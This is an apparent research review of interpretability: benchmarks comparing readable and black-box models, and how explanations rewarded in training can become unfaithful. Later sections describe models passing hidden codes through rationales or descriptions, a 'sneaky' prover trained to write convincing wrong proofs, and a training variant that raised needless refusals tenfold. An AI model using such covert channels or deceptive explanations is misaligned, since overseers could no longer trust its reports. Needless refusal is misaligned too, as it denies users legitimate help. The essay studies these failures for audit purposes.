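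| Defects in software | Pairs wrong | 26.4% | 24.7% | 22.7% |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | Pairs wrong | 19.3% | 15.5% | 16.3% |
| Noise from an aerofoil | Typical error | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| House prices in Miami | Typical error | 9,823 | 7,961 | 7,711 |

The pattern fits Rudin and Semenova's argument about noise in data. Whether someone repays a loan depends on many things that nobody recorded, so all the models make similar mistakes. Measurements of aerofoil sound are much more regular, so a flexible model can find more patterns in them. An EBM uses functions of one or two inputs, so it will also miss any effect that depends on three or more inputs together. That probably matters for the aerofoil, where the sound depends jointly on frequency, speed and shape.

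Among the yes/no tasks, the EBM trails LightGBM most on the coupon data, which come from a 2017 paper on interpretable classification by Tong Wang, Rudin and colleagues. A black box can therefore do better even on a dataset that researchers chose to demonstrate readable models.

### Tabular foundation models

Most models learn each dataset from scratch, but developers train a tabular foundation model in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A user then gives the model rows with known outcomes and new rows without them, and it predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. Such a model is even harder to understand than an ordinary network, because each prediction depends on millions of weights and on all the rows the user supplied.

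The foundation model TabPFNv2 accepts up to 10,000 training rows and 500 inputs. On 19 yes/no tasks within those limits, the EBM gets on average 0.8 points more pairs wrong than TabPFNv2 and just under 0.4 points more than LightGBM. The effect of comparing the EBM with TabPFNv2 instead of LightGBM varies by dataset. It made almost no difference for diabetes and home equity loans, but TabPFNv2 nearly halved the number of wrong pairs in the bankruptcy data, on which the EBM had been ahead of LightGBM. For aerofoil noise, the EBM's error is 80% higher than TabPFNv2's.

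Newer versions of TabPFN have moved further ahead in the rankings. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* copied the TabArena leaderboard in June 2026, listing ratings of 1272 for an EBM, 1433 for LightGBM and 1673 for TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3's 401-point lead over the EBM implies that it should win on about 91% of datasets. The ratings don't measure the margin, because a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by ten points. They also depend on which other models are on the leaderboard, so the smaller gap between LightGBM and EBMs doesn't show that EBMs have improved. Some of the people behind TabArena also develop TabPFN, but they disclose this and publish their code and results for others to check.

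Traditional methods still beat foundation models on some datasets. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets and reports that foundation models do well with up to 100,000 training rows, but that tuned traditional methods beat them on larger datasets and on grouped data, where, for instance, several rows belong to the same patient and the model has to make predictions for new patients. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest foundation models won about 83% of the time on a benchmark of 189 classification tasks. Sums of decision trees tended to win on yes/no tasks with more than 44,000 rows, and on smaller datasets with many categorical columns, such as occupation or region.

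The winning models in those cases are also black boxes, so an EBM may still lose. In TabArena's data on 150,000 borrowers, the EBM gets 13.5% of pairs wrong and LightGBM 13.3%. The gap is wider on a dataset of about 130,000 rows used to predict whether airline passengers were satisfied, where the figures are 1.4% and 0.5%. A black box's advantage on large datasets can be substantial or very small.

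Simple models still give up little or no accuracy on some noisy yes/no tasks, including two in medicine and lending. The claim that this holds for tabular data in general was already doubtful for numerical outcomes, and foundation models have made it harder to defend.

### Why the studies disagree

#### What counts as interpretable

Researchers use the same label for very different models. Billa and colleagues include k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training cases and has no graph or formula to read. Other studies might count only linear models and small trees. This matters because, in TabArena, switching from an EBM to a linear model loses far more accuracy than switching from LightGBM to an EBM.

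An EBM isn't always readable in practice. Three of TabArena's datasets, all about the effects of chemical compounds, have more than a thousand inputs each. An EBM for any of them could have over a thousand graphs, more than anyone will read. TabArena doesn't measure how much accuracy such a model would lose if it were cut down to a readable size.

Even within one class of models, accuracy depends on how small the model must be. Billa and colleagues found that optimal sparse trees had far fewer nodes than ordinary decision trees and were only slightly less accurate. But they had limited the ordinary trees to a depth of six, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much accuracy sparse trees lose relative to large trees.

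#### Unequal tuning

A model usually does better when its developers run the test. The developers of IGANN, an additive model built from small neural networks, reported that it could outperform EBMs. Billa and colleagues found the opposite and attributed the difference to the earlier study's settings, which turned off one of the EBM's main advantages, its ability to use pairs of inputs.

Averaging several versions of a model matters too. In TabArena, Erickson and colleagues averaged several tuned versions of each of the top three models, which were two neural networks and LightGBM. Without this averaging, all three would rank below CatBoost, which, like LightGBM, is a sum of decision trees. Researchers who tune black boxes only lightly can easily conclude that these models have no advantage over simple ones.

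#### Averages that hide the exceptions

Suppose two studies each compare a readable model with a black box on 20 datasets. In the first, the black box is half a point more accurate on every dataset. In the second, the two models are equally accurate on 19 datasets, and the black box is ten points more accurate on the other.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on 19 datasets | 0.5 points each | 0 |
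| Gap on the other dataset | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| Average gap | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 points | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 points |
| Datasets on which the black box wins | 20 | 1 |

The average accuracy gap is the same in both studies, but rankings make the black box look like the outright winner in the first and barely ahead in the second. A standard significance test based on ranks would also find a clear difference in the first study and none in the second. Yet a bank with 10,000 applicants that chose the readable model would make only 50 extra mistakes in the first case. In the second, it would make either none or 1,000, depending on whether its data resembled the twentieth dataset.

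Real results are less extreme. On the coupon data, one of the 29 yes/no tasks in TabArena, the gap between LightGBM and the EBM is 3.8 points, almost ten times the average across the 29 tasks. That one dataset accounts for a third of the total gap.

The choice of units has a similar effect. For airline passengers, the EBM is 0.9 points worse than LightGBM, which also means it gets nearly three times as many pairs wrong. Which figure is more relevant depends on how much harm the mistakes do. When errors are already rare, differences in percentage points make the accuracy given up for readability look small, but a ratio can make a trivial difference look important, as when two models get 0.8% and 0.9% of pairs wrong.

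#### Small and noisy data

A comparison may also find no gap because its dataset is too small to reveal one. On TabArena's diabetes dataset, which has 768 people, the EBM's result varied by about 2.3 points depending on how the researchers divided the people into training and test sets. A real difference of half a point is hard to detect against that much variation, even after many repetitions. Many older benchmarks contain even smaller datasets, and Erickson and colleagues excluded those with fewer than 500 training cases from TabArena.

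A readable model can score about as well as a black box because the test set is too small to show a difference, even one that may matter when an organisation uses the model on a million people. The scores can also be close because noise in the outcomes limits how much better a black box can be. Researchers need a larger test set to tell these explanations apart. If the gap stays near zero as the test set grows, the readable model predicts about as well as the black box on that data.

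#### Inputs that experts have already prepared

Many tabular datasets include variables designed by people who know the subject. Credit data, for example, often include the share of a credit limit that someone has used, as well as the amount owed and the limit. A readable model can use this ratio directly to represent a rule such as "risk rises sharply above 80%". With only the two raw amounts, it would need a function of both. If the data were instead a year of individual bank transactions, training would have to identify which of thousands of possible summaries matter.

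The choice of datasets therefore affects how much accuracy simple models appear to give up. Some older collections included tables of measurements from images, among them at least 16 datasets of handwritten digits or letters. Erickson and colleagues removed these because people now solve such tasks with other methods. In Breiman's tests, the forest's advantage over a single tree was much greater on letters than on the diabetes data. A study that includes such tables will probably find a larger loss of accuracy than one that leaves them out.

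TabArena also uses the columns as they are, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that preparing better inputs could change the ranking. If an expert adds one good ratio of two columns, it might improve an EBM more than it improves a foundation model that can already learn the ratio from the original columns.

### Images and text

The loss of accuracy is easier to see with raw text and images. In 2013, Richard Socher and colleagues tested several methods of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A naive Bayes model, which adds up a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, classified 83.1% of them correctly. In 2018, Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google reported 94.9% on the same test for their language model BERT, which is old and small by current standards. The naive Bayes model is easy to inspect, but it made more than three times as many mistakes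 as BERT.

For images, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a partly readable model in 2019. It divides a photograph into overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels, scores each patch separately for every category, and averages the scores, much as an additive model adds up its terms. A person can see which patches contributed to the answer. The correct category was among the model's top five guesses for 87.6% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. An ordinary network of similar design reaches about 93%, so using patches raises the error rate from roughly 7% to 12%. The model gives up this accuracy for only a partial explanation, because a neural network that nobody can read still scores each patch.

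These gaps are larger than most of those on tabular data, but they come from a few examples. There is no benchmark like TabArena in which researchers tune readable models for images and text as carefully as black boxes. For more demanding tasks, such as answering open questions or writing code, there is no fully readable competitor to test.

### Accuracy and compute

Readable models can also need more compute, though on tabular data the difference is mostly small. In TabArena, training an EBM with default settings takes a median of 4.7 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 2.0 seconds for LightGBM. The EBM predicts faster, taking 0.04 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 0.14 for LightGBM and 0.31 for TabPFNv2, which runs on a graphics processor. Billa and colleagues report that optimal sparse trees take about a hundred times as long to train as ordinary trees, but the researchers still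 kept every training run within a five-minute limit.

Designers of language models can partly choose whether to give up accuracy or use more computation in exchange for readability. A weight-sparse transformer like those of Gao and colleagues needs at least 100 times as much computation to match a dense one, so it would predict worse with the same amount. A claim that a readable network "matches" an ordinary one therefore means little without the amount of computation each used. A 100-fold increase is impractical at the size of the best current models, so in practice a weight-sparse model at that scale would be less accurate.

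### Which claims hold for which data

Rudin claims that a readable model can usually match a black box's accuracy. There is good evidence for this when the task is a yes/no prediction from a table of noisy data with well-prepared columns. Such tasks cover much of lending and some of medicine, the areas she cares about most. Most of this evidence is for additive models, which can have dozens of graphs. There is much less evidence for models that fit on an index card.

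For physical measurements and other numerical outcomes with little noise, an additive model is likely to lose a noticeable amount of accuracy, and sometimes a lot. A short formula may do better if an accurate one exists and the search finds it. For raw images and text, nobody has shown that a fully readable model comes close to the accuracy of the best networks.

These averages can't show how much accuracy a simple model would give up on a particular dataset, but testing this takes little effort. *General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a linear model or a small tree, then trying an additive model, and only then something more complex, measuring the gain at each step. An organisation can then decide whether the last gain is worth losing a model that its staff can read.

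Such a test may still overstate how much accuracy the readable model gives up, because it holds the data fixed. In practice, people who can read a model may help correct its data, as the engineers did in Rudin's work on manhole fires.

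## Whether explanations rewarded in training stay faithful

Where readable models predict badly, as they do with images and text, some researchers train an unreadable network to give a short explanation with each answer. Training rewards explanations that are brief and lead to the right answer, but an explanation can do both and still be false about how the network works. Pruned circuits and sparse autoencoders can also score well and be false, but here training can change the network itself so that its explanations score well.

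The best-studied problem is leakage, which means that information reaches the prediction through an explanation without being part of what the explanation says.

### Highlighting a few words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together to predict ratings from beer reviews. A selector reads the whole review and marks some of its words, which researchers call the rationale. A predictor sees only the marked words and predicts the rating. Training minimises

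(prediction error)² + λ₁ × (words marked) + λ₂ × (switches between marked and unmarked)

The second term favours short rationales, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. One phrase in the middle of a review causes two switches between marked and unmarked words, however long it is, while six scattered words cause twelve. The selector gets no labels showing which words to mark.

A good rationale for a high appearance rating would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Lei and colleagues checked the rationales on about 1,000 reviews whose sentences people had labelled by topic. Of the words their best version marked for appearance, 96% were in sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a method based on a network's attention weights.

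This shows that the selector finds the right topic, but not that the predictor uses the words as a reader would. Lei and colleagues assume that people can interpret a selection if it is short.

#### A comma for one class and a full stop for the other

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes how that assumption can fail. Suppose every review is positive or negative. The selector sees the whole review, so it can learn to classify it without the predictor. If it marks a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones, the predictor can read the label from the punctuation.

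This code can achieve a lower loss than an honest rationale. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.01 (invented values), a six-word phrase adds a penalty of 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, while a single comma adds 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. The phrase may also leave out something the predictor needs, whereas the comma conveys the selector's conclusion exactly.

A stricter limit on length doesn't solve the problem. The average beer review has about 145 words, so a selector that may mark only one word still has about 145 choices. That is enough to send about seven bits, and a yes/no label needs only one. For instance, the selector could mark the first word for one class and the last word for the other.

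The same study tested a selector that received another network's guess at the label, based on the full review. The guess makes a code easier to learn. As a remedy, the study tested adding a third network that predicts the label from the unmarked words, and rewarding the selector when those predictions are poor. If the selector marks only a comma, words like "gross" stay unmarked, so the third network predicts the label correctly and the selector loses reward.

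With about 10% of the words marked, the results were:

| Selector | Correct predictions | Marked words in the right sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Original design with third network | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Selector that receives a guess | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Selector that receives a guess, with third network | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The guess raised accuracy by five points but made the rationales much worse. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the least trustworthy version. The third network restored most of the rationales' lost quality and lowered accuracy by about one point.

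The third network worked less well on a harder version of the task, in which all the sentences were about appearance. Without it, a separate network could predict the label from the unmarked words 85.8% of the time. Training with the third network reduced this to 73.6%, so plenty of evidence was still outside the rationale. The third network also checks only what the selector leaves out, so if the length limit allows, a selector could mark all the relevant words plus a comma, and the predictor could rely on the comma alone.

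#### A blank can also be a signal

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026) prove that a natural objective for tabular data permits similar leakage. A selector marks the inputs that matter for each case, and the method replaces the others with a fixed value, usually zero. The objective is the prediction error plus a penalty for each marked input.

Suppose a shop sells ice cream whenever the temperature is at least 25°C and never when it is colder. An honest selector would mark the temperature every day. The proof starts with this honest solution and improves its score:

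1. On warm days, the selector stops marking the temperature, so the predictor receives a blank.
2. The predictor treats a blank as "warm".
3. All the predictions stay the same, but on warm days the selector marks one input fewer, so the penalty falls.

The honest solution therefore can't be the best one under this objective. The argument applies to any input whose exact value doesn't matter, only the range it falls in. If 80% of days are warm, the explanation can omit the temperature on those days, even though temperature is the only thing that matters.

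The proof shows that a dishonest solution with a better score exists, not that training will find it. To see how often it does, Ellinson and colleagues generated data with 11 inputs. One input determined which of the others mattered, so it was always important, but a code could leave it unmarked in half the cases. Two earlier methods, INVASE and L2X, marked it in only about 51% and 58% of cases.

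Two remedies worked in this test. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues had already identified the problem and proposed REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random selections of inputs before training the selector. The blanks in a random selection carry no information, so the predictor never learns a code. REAL-X marked the important input every time. Their evaluation method, EVAL-X, uses a similar predictor to detect codes in other methods' rationales. If the original predictor can get the answer from a rationale but a predictor that has never seen the code cannot, the rationale probably contains a code.

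Hide&Seek still trains both networks together but replaces each unmarked input with a random value from the same column, so the predictor receives, for example, an ordinary temperature instead of a blank. The median result over 20 runs was also 100%, and a typical run took 5 seconds, compared with 76 for REAL-X.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible in an ideal version, where the random values are consistent with the marked inputs. However, they treat the selection as fixed, while a real selector's choice depends on the case. Suppose half of all days are warm, and the selector omits the temperature only on those days. The random replacement is warm half the time. Because cold days always show their true temperature, a warm reading can come only from a warm day, so some information still leaks. But the predictor gets a cold reading on the other half of the warm days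 and will usually misclassify them. Omitting the temperature this way reduces accuracy on a quarter of all days, so training favors it much less.

Preventing leakage also doesn't guarantee that a method selects the right inputs. In a test on real credit-card data with strongly related inputs and artificial outcomes, 28–39% of the inputs Hide&Seek marked on the three hardest tasks were irrelevant.

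### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck explains its answer with named concepts instead of selected inputs. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. One network converts an image into scores for concepts such as "has a beak" or "has black wings", and a second, usually simpler, model predicts the animal's species from the scores. Training uses images that people have labelled with the concepts and the species. If a score is wrong, a user can correct it and see how the answer changes.

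Leakage occurs because the scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose crows and blackbirds both have black wings, but the network learns to give crows a score of 0.91 and blackbirds 0.94. A reader sees "yes" for black wings in both cases, but the second model can use the difference to tell the birds apart. If it can distinguish 100 levels of each score, ten concepts can carry about 66 bits, compared with 10 bits for ten yes/no answers.

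Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. Their concepts were whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five, but the images for the main task contained neither. The correct answer to both questions was always no, yet the scores still helped a model predict whether the digit was odd or even.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 closes most of this channel. Designers can also train the concept network first, on the concept labels alone, so that the error on the final answer never changes the scores. Both methods lose accuracy if the list leaves out a concept that matters. Even with rounding, if both parts train together with a weak penalty for wrong concepts, the network can score "has a beak" as 1 when there is no beak because that helps the final prediction.

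Barbiero and colleagues formalise this aim by requiring that a model's concepts determine its output, and that each concept has the same meaning in the model as it has for the user. They claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design, and report that language models built to satisfy their conditions match equivalent opaque ones. Accuracy alone can't confirm such a claim for concept models in general, because leakage also raises accuracy. Researchers also need to test whether the concept scores contain more information than their names imply.

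#### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to a language model with eight billion weights. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts that people can understand, and to its training data. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and claims that its performance is within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved with scale across a thousandfold range of compute.

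These claims come from the model's maker, Guide Labs. Its description of the released software includes "epsilon", which it calls a small correction term for reconstruction. Any information in epsilon bypasses the concepts, so holding the concepts constant does not completely determine the output. Even a small term can matter if it changes which token the model ranks highest. Outsiders could test whether it does by setting epsilon to zero, because the company has released the model, though not its training code.

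A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, suggests that training the model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts causing its decisions, though the post is tentative about how the model works. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) partly addresses this concern by describing how suppressing concepts changes harmful outputs, such as instructions for explosives. If this works reliably, the concepts do affect the output, but they could still carry additional information, like the score for black wings.

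Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands more concepts that nobody trained the model to learn, including one for British spelling and one for broken text encoding. Someone has to name these concepts after training, so their labels can be wrong in the same ways as labels for sparse autoencoder features.

### Rewarding a network for looking simple

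Designers can also leave the network's structure alone and penalise it when a separate explanation looks too complicated or relies on the wrong evidence.

Mike Wu, Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed tree regularisation in 2017. During training, they fit a decision tree that imitates the network's answers and penalise the network according to the tree's average path length, which is the average number of questions the tree asks per case. Like L0, the path length changes in jumps and provides no gradient, so they train another small network to estimate it from the main network's weights and use the small network's gradient.

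In tests on medical records and speech, tree-regularised networks predicted better than networks trained with L1 or L2 penalties when the trees had to be small. The trees agreed with their networks on roughly 80–95% of test cases.

Rudin's objection to imitations applies to the remaining cases. Unlike an ordinary tree fitted after training, the penalty makes the network easier to imitate, but it depends only on the network's answers, not on how the network reaches them. It also has little effect on how the network behaves on cases unlike the training data.

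#### Heat maps that point to the right place

Explanation-guided learning penalises a network when its explanations differ from what people consider relevant. For an image classifier, the explanation is a heat map, and the penalty grows when the map highlights anything outside the object. This is meant to stop the network from relying on backgrounds and other shortcuts.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether explanations rewarded in training stay faithful. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a clue to the type of clothing, such as a coloured square in the corner. In some training sets, the clue was right 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on images where the clue was useless.

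Penalising the heat map changed the explanations much more than the behaviour. The share of highlighting on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on the test images rose by at most 1.6 points on average, and the improvement was inconsistent.

Training the network on versions of the images that showed only the clothing changed what it relied on more effectively than correcting its heat maps did. This training made the network rely more on the clothing and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. It helped less when the clue was a tint over the whole picture, because hiding the background doesn't remove the tint.

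### Explanations in words

Language models can write their own explanations, so designers can reward explanations that pass some test. The result depends on what the test measures.

#### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used a game between language models to make solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check. They had found that training only for correct answers could make the solutions harder for people to follow.

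In the game, a prover writes solutions and a much smaller model, the verifier, learns to judge whether they are correct. The prover is sometimes "helpful", earning reward for correct solutions the verifier accepts, and sometimes "sneaky", earning reward for wrong solutions the verifier accepts. Each round of sneaky solutions gives the verifier new mistakes to learn from, so over time the helpful prover has to write solutions that will be accepted by a verifier that is better at catching mistakes.

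People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for correct answers. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same process taught a model to write incorrect solutions that seem convincing.

The solutions can be useful without being faithful. In mathematics, each step follows from earlier ones, so a person who has checked every step of a proof can accept it however the network found the answer. A medical prediction usually can't be proved this way, so a clear argument for it may be persuasive without being the reason the model made the prediction. Training the verifier also requires problems with known answers.

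#### Explanations that predict behaviour

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) reward a language model's explanation for predicting what the model does. They ask the model how it behaves in some type of situation and, in a separate conversation, put it in one. Training can change the explanation to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the explanation, or both.

The simplest test used imaginary biased coins. The model learned to produce flips of each named coin and then had to state the coin's probability of heads. It was scored on how probable its own flips would be if the stated number were correct. If seven of ten flips are heads, a stated probability of 70% makes them about 2.3 times as likely as 50% does, so an accurate answer scores higher. On coins not used in this training, the fit between stated and actual probabilities rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect.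 A model given the right answers directly for many of the other coins reached 0.62.

Rules in ordinary language are harder to score, because a vague rule can fit almost any behaviour. When Pres and colleagues trained a model to describe how it handles risky requests, it tended to give "be safe" as its rule for everything. If training could also change the model's behaviour, a model that said it refused everything, and did, would also score perfectly.

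They used three safeguards against this. The prompt required the model to say what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. The same language model played a jury whose members followed conflicting ethical theories, so that only a vague rule would divide them. When training changed the model's behaviour, a further reward discouraged needless refusals.

With these safeguards, Llama-3.1-8B's explanations became much more informative. Another model, Gemini, read each rule and wrote requests that the rule implied Llama would refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards. It also complied with 99% of the requests that its rules implied it would accept.

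Changing the behaviour instead reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of ordinary requests rose from about 1% to 10%. Gemini predicted Llama's refusals less accurately with the rules from this version than with no rule.

The method needs training examples on both sides of each rule. It failed to produce precise rules for Qwen3-8B, which refused so few requests that vague and specific rules scored alike. Pres and colleagues also expect it to miss rare behaviour, and they didn't test it on requests designed to break the rules.

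A rule that predicts every refusal may still be unfaithful in the sense that matters for many audits. A model's stated rule could be that it refuses requests about weapons, when it actually responds to a few words that usually appear in them. The rule would then fail on a weapons request that avoids those words. Pres and colleagues explicitly judge explanations by their predictive value, which is useful for anticipating ordinary behaviour but does not reveal what the model computes.

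### Private codes between two models

A natural-language autoencoder comes closer to describing the computation. One language model, the verbaliser, describes a network's activations in words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recreate them from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain information about the activations, but its sentences may still be false.

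*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on a small network trained on stories built from a template, so the right description was always known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbaliser placed her at a market with a mirror, but the description still scored 0.94 out of 1. Replacing "mirror" with another wrong object lowered the score. The two models had developed a private code, in which the verbaliser used false words to pass information about the activations to the reconstructor.

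Codes of this kind appeared in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto confirmed that the codes were private by swapping in a reconstructor that had never seen the verbaliser's descriptions. With the new reconstructor, the score depended much less on the coded words but still depended on the true ones.

A publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B passed the test in a different way. Its descriptions scored 0.84, but changing a specific claim affected the score in only about 2% of 1,517 cases. That figure underestimates how many claims matter, because changing one claim is not a very sensitive check. Still, the score held up under paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto hid the meaningful words. It therefore mostly reflected the general topic, and a description could get the details wrong with almost no loss of reward.

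#### Training the network to be readable

Rewarding the verbaliser for claims that affected the reconstruction didn't help, because it learned to rearrange its sentences instead. Dingeto therefore used decodability training to change the network that the verbaliser describes. During this training, simple linear readers predict chosen facts from the network's activations, in this case the name, place and object in each story. The network's objective includes the readers' errors, so the network learns to store those facts in a form that is easy to read.

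New verbalisers trained on these networks stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, and no private codes appeared in five runs. The networks' own predictions were hardly any worse.

An automated auditor then compared each claim with the answer of a newly trained linear reader, and counted a claim as checked only if the reader was at least 90% confident. For the ordinary network, the auditor could check 37% of 1,200 claims about the chosen facts. It caught 27 of the 733 false claims and raised no false alarms. After decodability training, it could check all 1,200 claims, and all were true. This comparison used one type of story, one training run and one confidence threshold.

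The verbaliser also made 800 claims about events the network had not yet read about. Of these, 706 were false even after decodability training. The auditor couldn't flag any of them, because the activations contained nothing to compare them with.

The improvement only partly carried over to Pythia-160M, a 160-million-weight language model trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to record which of them had appeared recently. When a verbaliser mentioned one of these words, it was right about 44% of the time, compared with 6% without this training. Linear readers were much better than the verbaliser at telling its true claims from its false ones, but they gained no advantage on words outside the chosen set.

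Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the readers. Using the readers at every tenth step preserved most of the benefit, so a developer would have to keep using them throughout later training. A more basic limitation is that the method shows that the network stores a fact, but not that it uses the fact. When Dingeto altered the stored facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

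Keeping the explainer independent of its judge has worked better than the other safeguards in these experiments. It worked when researchers trained the predictor before the selector, replaced the reconstructor, or used newly trained linear readers. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and artificial data, where researchers knew the right explanation. The tests on larger language models measured whether people could check a solution or whether a rule predicted refusals, and a model can pass both without revealing how it reached its answer.

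## What people can and cannot audit

An audit can fail even when the explanation is short and faithful, because the reader may not notice the model's fault. Supporters of readable models often cite a medical case in which readers did notice one. Experiments with larger groups of people have been less encouraging.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in an American project on the cost of health care trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the networks rated the survivor as higher risk 14% of the time on one dataset, compared with 23% for logistic regression.

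Another, less accurate system learned if-then rules. One of them was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This surprised the researchers, so they asked the project's doctors. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and they probably also sought help sooner because they paid attention to their breathing. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would withhold from asthmatics the treatment that had kept their risk low.

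The team chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked their risk wrongly 14.2% of the time, compared with 15.7% for logistic regression and 15.4% for a random forest. Its graph for asthma showed the same pattern as the old rule. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

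The graph for heart rate showed a problem with the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset contained no patients in that range. Staff had apparently recorded all normal heart rates as zero.

Some graphs were harder to judge, such as the one for age, where predicted risk jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they also say the second jump could be an artefact of the model. The asthma pattern attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors knew, but a reader may accept a fault that has a plausible explanation.

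### Why accuracy on new patients could not reveal the fault

The researchers tested their models on patients whose records they had not used for training, but these patients had received the same kind of care as the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die when they go to intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is right about the test patients, while one that predicts 25% looks badly wrong. Repairing the model therefore lowers its test score, and a larger test set from the same hospitals would only confirm the 5%. Caruana (2022) also notes in his slides that the model gets a high test score partly because it has learned patterns like this one.

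Whether the prediction is a fault depends on its use. Caruana points out that the model would suit an insurer who wants to know how many patients will die under usual care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care, but the data contain little evidence about asthmatics who stayed at home.

A readable model also doesn't show what the correct risk for asthmatics is. If the doctors delete the asthma term, the model gives asthmatics the same risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low. They can redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but they have to use their own knowledge to decide by how much. Removing the asthma column before training may not help, because related inputs, such as wheezing, can take over part of its effect. Caruana recommends keeping such variables in the data and editing the model after training.

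### What the case shows about the neural network

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues wrote that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern if the rule-based system had. Two years later, Caruana was "pretty sure" of it. Neither account includes a test. The inference is unproven but reasonable, since the networks were more accurate and learned from data that contained the pattern.

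The team could have tested how the network treated asthma without examining the network's internals. They could have changed the asthma entry to "no" in the records of asthmatic patients and compared the network's predictions before and after. If the predicted risk rose, the network was treating asthma as protective. The same test on the other 45 inputs might also have revealed the pattern for chest pain, which the rules had missed. However, the network's predictions could also have relied on inputs related to asthma, in which case changing one entry would have had little effect.

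The researchers could have repaired the asthma problem in the network, for example by retraining it without asthmatics, but they rejected the network because they didn't know what other patterns it had learned. They wondered, for instance, whether pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, which would lead the network to recommend sending them home. The later discovery about chest pain justified this concern and showed that one readable model can miss patterns that another finds in data from the same project.

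### Do visible weights help people correct mistakes?

The pneumonia team were specialists deliberately looking for problems. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied people who simply use a model. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

In one experiment, all participants who were given a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. The only differences were whether the model used two inputs or eight and whether participants could see its weights. The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

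In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price of about $1.5 million was much too high because the model counted bathrooms without regard to the number of bedrooms.

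People who saw the two-input model with its weights predicted its output much better than the other groups did. The published statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely these two groups followed the model, so it could have missed a smaller one. On average, participants would have done better by copying the model's price than by adjusting it.

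On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the model less than people who could not. The difference was about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The later experiments varied the conditions (the effect sizes are calculated from the published statistics):

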